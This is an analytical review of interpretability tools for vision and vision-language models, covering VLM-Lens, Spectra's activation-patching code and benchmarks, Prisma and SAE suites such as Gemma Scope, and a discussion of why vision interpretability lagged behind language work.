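VLM-Lens saves activations but does not edit them, so it cannot perform activation patching. Sheta and colleagues say that it does not directly support attention analysis or circuit discovery, and that users would have to write their own functions for these. Its current design also rules out methods such as Grad-CAM, which use gradients to find the parts of an image that influenced an output.

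Speed varies widely between models. Sheta and colleagues timed ten of them on 2,690 photos, including the time to save the results. LLaVA 1.5 took 1,566 seconds, or 0.58 seconds per photo, but their table lists 0.291. All ten per-photo times in the table are half of what the totals imply. Either the runs covered twice as many examples, or the per-photo times are wrong.

### What a probe can find in a VLM

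Sheta and colleagues demonstrated the library with probes, small classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's activations. They used questions from CLEVR, a collection of synthetic images of simple objects. A typical question asks for the colour of a small cylinder made of the same material as another object. They averaged each example's activations over all input tokens and trained a small network with 512 hidden units to predict the answer. They compared this probe with a control trained on shuffled answers.

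Sheta and colleagues tested a middle layer and the last layer of eight models. Probes on Qwen2-VL and MiniCPM-o were almost perfect for many question types. For LLaVA 1.5, the probes' advantage over the control was small, though usually statistically significant, and the researchers took this as a sign of weaker competence.

The averaging makes that conclusion less certain. LLaVA might store an answer clearly at the last token, just before its reply, and averaging over about 600 tokens would dilute it. The control also doesn't show whether the probe's information comes from the picture or the question, because shuffling the answers breaks their link with both. If some answers can be guessed from the question, a probe could beat the control without any visual information. Running the same questions with a blank image would test this.

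The second demonstration adapts the Stroop test, in which people see colour words printed in a different colour. One image shows the word "white" in yellow on a blue background. Sheta and colleagues prompted LLaVA for "the color in this image" without specifying which one. They compared its activations for these images with those for photos representing each colour.

They could detect all three colours. The background was the most prominent, as they expected, since it fills most of the image. More surprisingly, the colour named by the word was more prominent than the colour of its letters. Area can't explain this result, because the word and its colour occupy the same pixels. But finding out which colour drives LLaVA's answer would require changing the activations.

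### Patching one row of a picture with Spectra

Spectra does let users change them. Neo and colleagues built it on Hugging Face's Transformers, and its main class, `HookedVLM`, supports Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL, LLaVA 1.5 and SmolVLM. A registry stores a configuration for each supported checkpoint, so users don't have to look up its image placeholder or merge factor.

Two functions do most of the work of locating image tokens. `get_image_token_range` returns the positions where the image starts and ends in a prepared prompt. `process_image` returns an `ImageInfo` object with the height and width of the merged grid. The following code copies the last row of a dog photo into a run on a cat photo:

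```
model = HookedVLM.from_pretrained("Qwen/Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct")
point = "lm.blocks.0.hook_resid_pre"

def ask(photo):
    return model.prepare_messages("Which animal is this?", photo,
                                  assistant_prefill="It is a")

dog, cat = ask(dog_photo), ask(cat_photo)

with model.run_with_cache([point]) as cache:
    model.forward(dog)
saved = cache[point]

grid = model.process_image(dog_photo)
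offset = (grid.grid_h - 1) * grid.grid_w
a = model.get_image_token_range(dog)[0] + offset
b = model.get_image_token_range(cat)[0] + offset

def swap(module, args, kwargs, output):
    output[0, b:b + grid.grid_w] = saved[0, a:a + grid.grid_w]
    return output

with model.run_with_hooks([(point, swap)]):
    result = model.forward(cat)
```

`assistant_prefill` supplies the first words of the model's answer, so that the next token should be the animal's name. Spectra's hook names resemble those in TransformerLens and Prisma, but the code isn't interchangeable because Spectra's `run_with_cache` and `run_with_hooks` open a block of code, and its hook functions take four arguments instead of two.

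Neo and colleagues compare a similar experiment in Spectra and in plain Hugging Face code, and count 22 lines for Spectra and 50 for the plain version. The exact numbers depend on line breaks, but counting complete statements also gives a ratio of about two to one. The plain version has to look up Qwen's placeholder ID, attach and remove the hooks, and divide the encoder's grid by the merge factor. It also needs more code to find the image tokens, but because it searches for every placeholder, it would still work if text interrupted them.

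Both versions, like the code above, calculate the grid from the source image only. This is safe if both images have the same size, but Qwen's grid changes with the shape of the image. Suppose the source has 14 × 14 tokens and the target is a tall image with 20 rows of 10. Offsets 182 to 195, the last row of the source, would start in the target's second-to-last row and end halfway along its last, and the code would run without an error. Resizing both images to the same dimensions first avoids the problem.

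Spectra's developers test whether a patch changes the output, whether a hook that returns nothing leaves the output unchanged, and whether the library removes all hooks after an error. They also check that attention patterns calculated from cached scores match the model's own. They argue that current coding agents still get some details of interpretability code wrong. If so, using a library that already handles those details helps avoid mistakes as well as saving typing.

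### Counting objects in Qwen3-VL

Neo and colleagues used Spectra to study how Qwen3-VL-8B counts objects in pictures. The study follows up an observation about a single counting example in Neo's earlier paper on LLaVA, *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2025). That paper found that image tokens become easier to read as words in later layers, and that removing an object's tokens lowered the accuracy of identifying it by over 70%.

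The team first used the logit lens to read image tokens as words. In 95 of 100 images, the number the model gave as its answer appeared among the image tokens.

This is good evidence that the number can be read there, but its strength depends on how many places the search covered. Searching 196 image tokens across all 36 layers gives 7,056 readings per picture. The readings aren't independent, but if they were, a number that turned up by accident in one reading out of 2,400 would appear somewhere in about 95% of pictures. It would therefore help to know how often a wrong number, such as the answer plus one, also appears.

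The location is also interesting because, if the picture came before the question, the question could not have affected the picture's tokens. Any number in them must then be something the model works out about a picture whether or not it is asked to count.

*How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) suggests that a lens is more likely to find such words in later layers. It reports that image features align better with the middle and late layers of a language model than with the early layers, even though the projector feeds these features into the first layer.

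The second test asked whether the model reads its answer directly from those tokens. Neo and colleagues blocked attention to them from the final position, where the model predicts its next token. The standard way to do this is to add a mask m to the attention scores s before the softmax:

$$w_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(s_{t,j} + m_j)}{\sum_k \exp(s_{t,k} + m_k)}$$

Here t is the final position, and m is −∞ for blocked tokens and 0 for the rest. Blocked tokens get a weight of zero, and the weight they would have had goes to the other tokens.

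This changed only 4 of 100 answers. With a sample of that size, the true rate could be roughly 1% to 10%, so the final position rarely needs to read from these tokens directly. Their information may still reach it indirectly, because the question tokens come after the image and can collect the count, then pass it to the final position. Other image tokens might also hold the same count.

Blocking the question's tokens from reading the same image tokens would test the indirect route. If the answers still didn't change, the readable numbers would look more like a by-product. Blocking an equal number of random image tokens for comparison would show whether even the four changes mean anything.

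In the third test, the team patched activations between two images at different layers. In early layers, the image tokens determine the count the model outputs. The effect shifts to the later text positions at around layers 15 to 25. In later layers, the text positions already contain the information, and changing the image tokens makes little difference.

Only this test, of the three, shows what determines the answer, but it covers a single image pair, and the crossover could come earlier for two cups than for nine. The result fits *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2025), which found that information moves from the image into the question's tokens and reaches the last position only in the higher layers. It also fits the blocking test, since attention from the final position to the image matters little in a model that works this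 way.

Patches at the earliest layers need some care in Qwen3-VL because the model adds features from inside the image encoder to the image tokens at several early layers of the language model. AWS's *How to onboard a Vision-Language Model to vLLM Neuron* lists this component as "deepstack feature injection". If a user replaces the image tokens only at layer 0, these additions bring back some information from the original picture. Qwen2.5-VL does not have this problem.

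Spectra also has a web app for exploring such cases. In one example, an attention head that helps predict the word "green" attends to a green rectangle and to several background tokens. The logit lens shows that these background tokens also decode to "green". A heatmap alone might have suggested that the head was partly attending to irrelevant tokens.

### The cost of hooks

Neo and colleagues measured Spectra's speed on 300 images with LLaVA-1.5-7B. In the two patching tests, they changed the last ten image tokens at every layer.

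| Operation | Total time | Increase over a plain run |
|---|---|---|
| Plain run | 24.0 s | |
| Saving hidden states, Hugging Face | 24.3 s | 1.3% |
| Saving hidden states, Spectra | 24.6 s | 2.1% |
| Saving attention patterns, Hugging Face | 26.7 s | 11.1% |
| Saving attention patterns, Spectra | 30.9 s | 28.4% |
| Patching the residual stream | 25.6 s | 6.4% |
| Patching attention heads | 41.4 s | 72.3% |

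Saving hidden states adds almost no time. Saving attention patterns takes longer because Spectra recalculates them after the run from the inputs to the query and key projections. Part of the 28.4% slowdown is unavoidable, since Hugging Face's own option also slows the model.

Head patching increases run time by 72.3% when it changes heads in all 32 layers at once. This adds 58 milliseconds per image, or about 2 milliseconds per layer if the layers contribute equally. Patching one head at a time edits only one layer per run, so it should increase run time by only 2% or 3%. The total time depends much more on the number of runs. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 heads, so testing each of them on one image pair takes about 84 seconds.

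All these percentages are relative to Hugging Face's code, which isn't the fastest way to run a language model. *vLLM-Lens*, which describes an unrelated tool with a similar name, estimates that Hugging Face Transformers is around ten times slower than vLLM, a library built for fast text generation. That estimate comes from a competing tool's developers. The speed difference matters most for experiments that generate a lot of text, and less for ones that need a single prediction per image.

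### Spectra's claims about other libraries

VLM-Lens offers only basic probing and saving of activations, but other tools that work with VLMs can also change them. Palit and colleagues' BLIP tool could already patch activations in 2023, and NNsight can edit them in any PyTorch model. Neo and colleagues' claim that existing VLM tools offer only basic probing and saving is therefore too broad.

Spectra also calls TransformerLens text-only, which was out of date when the paper appeared in July 2026. Larson listed LLaVA among the supported models when TransformerLens 3.0 came out on 17 April. The paper may have been written before then, but TransformerLens had first added LLaVA support more than a year earlier, in version 2.13.0. Ecosyste.ms' *Issues*, a record of changes to the project, suggests that version was released around February 2025.

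TransformerLens's early support for vision-language models was limited. Judging by its title, one proposed change let the text-generation function accept embeddings as input. A user could run the image encoder and projector separately and then pass their output to the language model in TransformerLens. The hooks covered only the language model, as Spectra's do.

For NNsight, the paper cites GitHub issue 498, which a user reported. GitHub numbers issues and code changes in one sequence, and NDIF released change 592 on 13 January 2026, so the issue is older than that. NNsight had a dedicated wrapper for VLMs by version 0.6. One user's difficulty with an older version is weak evidence of how well the current one works, so anyone choosing between the two libraries can test the model they need in both.

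Spectra's main advantage is that it locates the image's tokens in the input. With the Qwen3.5 adapter in TransformerLens, for example, users have to find the tokens for one row of an image themselves. However, that adapter includes the image encoder, while Spectra currently has hooks only in the language model. Spectra's hook names begin with `lm` so that the developers can add names for the image encoder later.

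Spectra alone cannot show where a model does its counting. The encoder's output might already contain the number, or the language model might work it out from separate objects, and distinguishing the two requires access to both parts of the model. Researchers could combine Spectra with PyTorch hooks on the encoder, or use NNsight for the whole experiment, though they would then have to locate the image tokens themselves.

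Spectra also doesn't handle images that a model splits into several crops. Models often split images to read small text or recognise small objects in large pictures, so those tasks are difficult to study with Spectra. Supporting crops would require a separate grid for each one and a way to match tokens that show the same object in an overview and in a close-up.

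## Did missing infrastructure slow vision interpretability?

Joseph and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper on Prisma that good tools and public weights drove progress in interpreting language models, and that vision work fell behind because it lacked both. Language researchers did get most of these tools first. But some people studied vision transformers without a shared library, and interest had moved to language models before TransformerLens existed.

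### How long each tool took to reach vision

TransformerLens came out in 2022, and Joseph announced Prisma on 13 March 2024. An early Prisma README, copied on the software-security site Socket, gives 2023 as the citation year. But 2024 is the fairer date because the first numbered release had no activation caching.

Anthropic's first large study of sparse autoencoders on a language model appeared in October 2023, and Fry trained one on CLIP within months. Suites covering every layer took longer. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released SAEs for all layers of two Google language models in August 2024. Prisma's all-layer suite followed in April 2025. (Counting from a smaller suite for GPT-2 Small, released in February 2024, makes the lag 14 months instead of eight.)

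Circuit tracing arrived later still. The researcher replaces every MLP with a transcoder, then freezes the attention patterns and normalisation at their values for one prompt. What remains between the latents is linear, so the contribution of latent s to a later latent t is a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, \mathbf{d}_s^{\top} J\, \mathbf{e}_t$$

Here a_s is the activation of s, d_s is the direction s writes, e_t is the direction t reads, and J describes how the frozen network carries a vector from s to t. The largest contributions form a graph that runs from the input to the predicted word.

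Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used transcoders to find circuits in language models in June 2024, and Anthropic published its attribution graphs in March 2025. In February 2026, Yang, Xiong and colleagues applied the method to Gemma 3 4B in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, which they describe as the first work of its kind for VLMs. Kim and colleagues had traced circuits in image encoders in 2025, but with SAEs. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (May 2026) links nouns and adjectives in captions to small regions of the image. *DifFRACT* (June 2026) covers an image generator and calls such analysis of diffusion transformers unexplored.

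| Tool | Language models | Vision or vision-language models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook library | TransformerLens, 2022 | Prisma, March 2024 | one to two years |
| SAE for a single layer | Anthropic, October 2023 | Fry, early 2024 | under a year |
| SAE suite for every layer | Gemma Scope, August 2024 | Prisma, April 2025 | 8 months |
| Circuit tracing with attribution graphs | Anthropic, March 2025 | Yang and colleagues, February 2026 | 11 months |
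| Shared SAE benchmark | SAEBench, 2024 | ViSAEBench, 2026 | one to two years |
| Library built for VLMs | TransformerLens, 2022 | Spectra, July 2026 | about four years |

The last row overstates the delay, because TransformerLens itself gained some LLaVA support in early 2025 and NNsight could already edit such models.

Fry's single-layer SAE is the best evidence against the strong claim that vision interpretability couldn't proceed without shared infrastructure. Fry needed only one model, one dataset and his own training code, so he didn't have to wait for a library. The lags are longer for projects that need sustained maintenance or agreement between groups. Missing infrastructure would produce this pattern if it slowed the field without stopping it, but so would a shortage of interested researchers.

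### Model code

Incompatible code created extra work for researchers. Palit and colleagues had to adapt causal tracing to BLIP's architecture before they could run any experiments, and anyone editing attention heads in both timm and OpenCLIP had to write different hooks for each. HookedViT removed most of this work for the models it supports.

However, a common interface only makes it easier to repeat an experiment on another model. *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models*, a review, notes that vision-language models (VLMs) differ from each other much more than language models do. They combine different encoders and language models, connect them with anything from a linear layer to cross-attention, and don't all train the encoder with the rest. A finding about one VLM is therefore less likely to hold for another, which would make individual results less valuable even if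 every model had the same hook names.

### Thousands of dictionaries for Gemma, dozens for CLIP

The difference in published weights is very large. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the successor to Gemma Scope, covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, each in a pretrained and a chat version. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every layer has four SAEs at each of three locations, plus eight transcoders. The five sizes have 188 layers in total, so this comes to about 4,500 SAEs and 3,000 transcoders across both versions, not counting the extra ones for selected layers.

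| | Prisma | CLIP-Scope | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | CLIP ViT-B/32, DINO ViT-B | OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, some layers of 27B | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B |
| SAEs | over 80 | 8 | over 2,000 | about 4,500 |
| Latents in each | 49,152 | 65,536 | 16,384 to about 1 million | 16,384 to about 1 million |
| Training tokens for each | 64 million per ImageNet pass (CLIP, all tokens) | 1.2 billion | 4 to 16 billion | largely the same method as Gemma Scope |

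Prisma's all-token CLIP dictionaries had about 1,300 training tokens per latent for each pass through ImageNet. Gemma Scope had between 15,000 and 244,000 per latent, depending on dictionary size. CLIP-Scope had about 18,000, so at least one vision suite had a comparable number of tokens for its size. The difference in coverage is clearer. A researcher who picks one of these Gemma models will usually find a dictionary for it, but one who picks a ViT probably won't.

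Missing weights were less clearly a serious obstacle, because vision dictionaries take little compute and storage to train. Lieberum and colleagues made Gemma Scope with over 20% of the compute that trained GPT-3, and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. The ViT-B/32 residual stream at all twelve layers for the whole of ImageNet takes up about 2.4 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. Several academic groups trained their own SAEs for CLIP, and many others could have, although few could have made Gemma Scope.

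VLMs are a harder case. Gemma 3 models with 4B or more parameters accept images, so Gemma Scope 2 already includes dictionaries for a VLM's language model. But McDougall and colleagues trained these dictionaries on text, so the dictionaries may reconstruct image tokens poorly.

Yang and colleagues trained their own transcoders for the 4B model. They used 144,000 passages of text, 144,000 captioned ImageNet pictures and 72,000 pictures with questions and answers. At 256 tokens per picture, that is about 55 million image tokens, slightly fewer than ViT-B/32 produces in one pass over ImageNet. Their training code extends Sparsify, so they did benefit from existing infrastructure, but it was built for language models.

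### Browsers and benchmarks

Neuronpedia is a website where anyone can look up an SAE latent, see the text that activates it and test it on new text. Its announcement as an SAE platform dates to March 2024, according to the reference list of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). Neuronpedia hosts demos for both Gemma Scope releases, and its developers made circuit visualisations for the second release.

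No public viewer for vision transformers appears to match Neuronpedia's scale, but several smaller ones exist. Fry, Daujotas, and Lim and colleagues each published one for their own SAE. Joseph's announcement of Prisma linked to Mindreader, which shows the images that most activate each neuron of TinyCLIP. One contributor used it to find a neuron for feet that seemed related to another for legs.

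The lack of a shared browser probably matters more for checking results than for producing them. A reader who doubts that a Gemma latent means what a paper claims can look it up in a minute. If a vision SAE doesn't have its own viewer, the reader has to download the weights, load the right model version and run thousands of images through it.

Vision interpretability had somewhat caught up with language in the availability of benchmarks by 2026. SAEBench, a set of standard tests for language SAEs, dates to 2024, according to the references in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025). Gohil and colleagues' ViSAEBench is the nearest equivalent for vision.

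Still, the lack of a benchmark cannot explain much of the gap, because language researchers did not agree on how to measure SAE quality either. Lieberum and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was no consensus on a reliable measure, and McDougall and colleagues repeated this a year later.

### Reading a latent without a vocabulary

In a language model, a researcher can multiply a latent's direction by the output matrix to see which words the latent makes more likely. Most vision encoders have no output vocabulary to score in this way. Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025) say in *Decoding Vision Transformers* that the logit lens is easy to run on a ViT but misses much of what its visual representations contain.

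They tried showing the result as a picture instead. An earlier method, Diffusion Lens, gives an intermediate activation to an image generator, which draws what the activation represents. They found that this works for the residual stream but doesn't show what a single attention head or MLP adds. Their version amplifies one component's output and patches the indirect effects on later components, so that the picture reflects that component's direct contribution.

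Another workaround is to reuse existing SAEs trained on language models. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* uses them to identify the latents that represent an image in the middle and late layers. This method needs a model that connects vision to language, so it doesn't work for DINO on its own.

Yang and colleagues had trouble interpreting image tokens even inside a language model. They could interpret latents that fire on text by reading the text, but wrote that activations on image tokens "remain opaque". To see which part of the picture each image token came from, they used attention from the last few layers of the SigLIP encoder. They averaged the attention matrices of the most focused heads in each layer, then multiplied the averages together to get a heatmap for each of the 256 image tokens. Experts then grouped and labelled the latents by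 hand.

The heatmap shows where the encoder gathered information for a token, which may differ from what activated the latent. For example, a collar and the fur next to it could both contribute to a token on which a "collar" latent is active.

Software hooks can give researchers a model's activations, but researchers still have to invent methods for interpreting them. If the lack of such methods was the main obstacle, a vision library as good as TransformerLens would have helped researchers collect many more activations without leading to many more explanations.

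### Small teams

Joseph's package page for Prisma, *Vision Transformer (ViT) Prisma Library*, names her as the creator and lists three other contributors. In the early README, she offered $5 to $20 for each conceptual error found in the code. An undated roadmap by Joseph and colleagues listed full documentation and complete test coverage as unfinished.

More contributors joined later. In *Open-Source Multimodal SAEs* (2025), one contributor describes improving SAE evaluation, adding a native version of CLIP's text encoder, and supporting more models, while using the library to study adversarial attacks.

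A small team can support fewer models, and Prisma's released SAEs cover only two. But TransformerLens also started as a one-person project, so the initial number of maintainers can't explain why it became standard so quickly. It had many more potential users than Prisma, and some of them became contributors.

Funding may have made a difference. In her 2024 post, Joseph thanked Canadian research funders, the Bank of Montreal and the technology community South Park Commons, and asked for sponsors. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for cross-layer transcoders, credits public funders and three funders with AI safety programmes (Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences). This fits the idea that safety funders preferred language models, but two acknowledgement sections are weak evidence. Joseph also developed Prisma partly within MATS, a training programme for alignment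 researchers, so it had some support from the safety community.

### Vision had a head start

Circuit research began with images. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI published a detailed study of InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies photographs. They found neurons that detect curves and traced how the network builds these curve detectors from simpler line detectors. A car detector combined earlier neurons for windows, car bodies and wheels, and responded most strongly to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spread its information about cars over neurons that mainly detected dogs, an early example of the problem SAEs are meant to solve.

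Vision interpretability researchers had good tools. Lucid, an open-source library for visualising neurons, came out in 2018. OpenAI Microscope, a public website with pictures of the neurons in eight vision models, opened in 2020 and gave them a large feature browser several years before Neuronpedia.

A lack of tools can't be the whole explanation, because vision interpretability had the tools, the methods and the best results early on, and still lost its lead. This was partly because vision models changed. Lucid's users studied filters in convolutional networks, which have no equivalent of an attention head. Neurons in vision transformers also tend to respond to more unrelated things, and attention makes it harder to follow information through the network.

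Researchers also moved to language models. Olah co-founded Anthropic in 2021, and by the end of that year his team had published a framework for understanding small language transformers. Nanda worked on that team and, frustrated with the open-source tools, wrote TransformerLens after leaving. Interest in language models therefore came before TransformerLens, their standard library, which then made it easier for others to join. Both explanations can be partly true, but the order suggests that a community with a clear interest builds the tools it needs.

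Joseph criticises this shift in *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability*. She writes that she is "pretty bearish" on putting language models ahead of other modalities, and that Meta's FAIR laboratory takes the same view.

In *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rudman gives a more technical reason why multimodal models remain underexplored, which is that researchers lacked good ways to corrupt images for causal experiments. Changing "John" to "Mary" in a sentence alters only one fact, but adding noise to a picture damages everything in it and may give the model an input unlike its training data. His proposed method, NOTICE, uses pairs of images that differ in one concept, such as a cat and a dog.

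This could explain a shortage of activation patching work, but not a shortage of SAEs, which don't need corrupted images. A shared collection of matched image pairs would also be infrastructure, but hook libraries don't provide one.

### The 2024 forum debate

Joseph's announcement described work on other modalities as crucial for safety, since future AI systems would use more than text. One commenter agreed that studying different kinds of models was a reasonable way to diversify, but objected to "crucial" because mechanistic interpretability hadn't yet done anything useful in any domain. The commenter compared the situation to fusion power, where the world will eventually need plants in many countries but the main obstacle today is getting one to work at all.

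Another participant replied that the aim was to understand models, and pointed to progress in explaining how language models learn from examples in a prompt. The commenter doubted that this was well understood, and wanted to see interpretability beat existing methods on a concrete problem, at least in a test setting. Joseph mostly agreed with the original objection and said it might change how she presented the project.

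If the commenter is right, a shortage of vision tools was never the main problem, and better tools would mainly help people apply unproven methods to more models. Some later vision results come close to the requested test. SAEs protected CLIP against misleading text about as well as an earlier defence did, and removing graffiti-like latents achieved most of the benefit of a specialised method. Neither on its own clearly beat the method it was compared with. Doubts also persist about SAEs for language models. Google DeepMind says it has given fundamental SAE research a lower priority, even as it released thousands of SAEs.

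A different commenter argued that image models could be the better place to make progress. Stable Diffusion is impressive yet far smaller than a comparable language model, so there is less to explain. Researchers also know the correct output for some image models. An image autoencoder should return its input, for example, whereas nobody knows the ideal probability for every possible next word. The commenter also suspected that language seems easier to understand than it is because people already have names for its parts. With images, researchers would have to deal with concepts that have no names.

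Joseph suggested that language might be the special case, since people have already divided the world into words, and that methods for other modalities might be more general. She also noted that DINO, which learns without text, may be free of some human biases but harder to interpret than CLIP.

The claim that missing infrastructure slowed vision interpretability is weaker if image models are small, need little compute to run and are partly easier to check. Researchers would then have needed less shared software to study them, yet fewer did. The difficulty of studying concepts that have no names, which Yang and colleagues and Takatsuki and colleagues ran into, helps explain why.

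### What adoption can show

In their roadmap, Joseph and colleagues describe "a cascade of related papers, blog posts, repos, and other projects" as a sign of success, which others can check. Vision studies multiplied in 2025 and 2026, but language research and VLMs grew at the same time, so a rise after March 2024 or April 2025 wouldn't show that Prisma caused it.

Prisma's code has few known uses: the team's own steering study, at least one outside user's SAE, and *Seeing Through Circuits*. Several of the more substantial results came from groups that trained their own dictionaries. These are only the studies that are easy to trace, so the true share that used Prisma could be higher or lower.

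A proper count would require searching the code published with vision papers for imports of Prisma, NNsight or TransformerLens and for downloads of released SAEs. Citations aren't enough, because many papers cite a library without running it. The most informative comparison would be of how quickly research grew on different models. Prisma made CLIP ViT-B/32 and DINO much easier to study with SAEs in 2025, but did nothing comparable for SigLIP. If missing SAE weights were the main obstacle, work on CLIP ViT-B/32 and DINO should have grown faster than work on SigLIP, after adjusting for each model's existing popularity.

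The rival explanations imply different publication patterns. If corrupting images was the bottleneck, patching studies should have increased after NOTICE while SAE studies continued as before. If people and money mattered most, new vision papers should come mainly from groups that had received grants or hired language researchers, whichever software they used. If the main obstacle was interpreting unlabeled latents, studies of CLIP should outnumber those of DINO even where the tools are equally good, because CLIP has a text encoder that can help label them.
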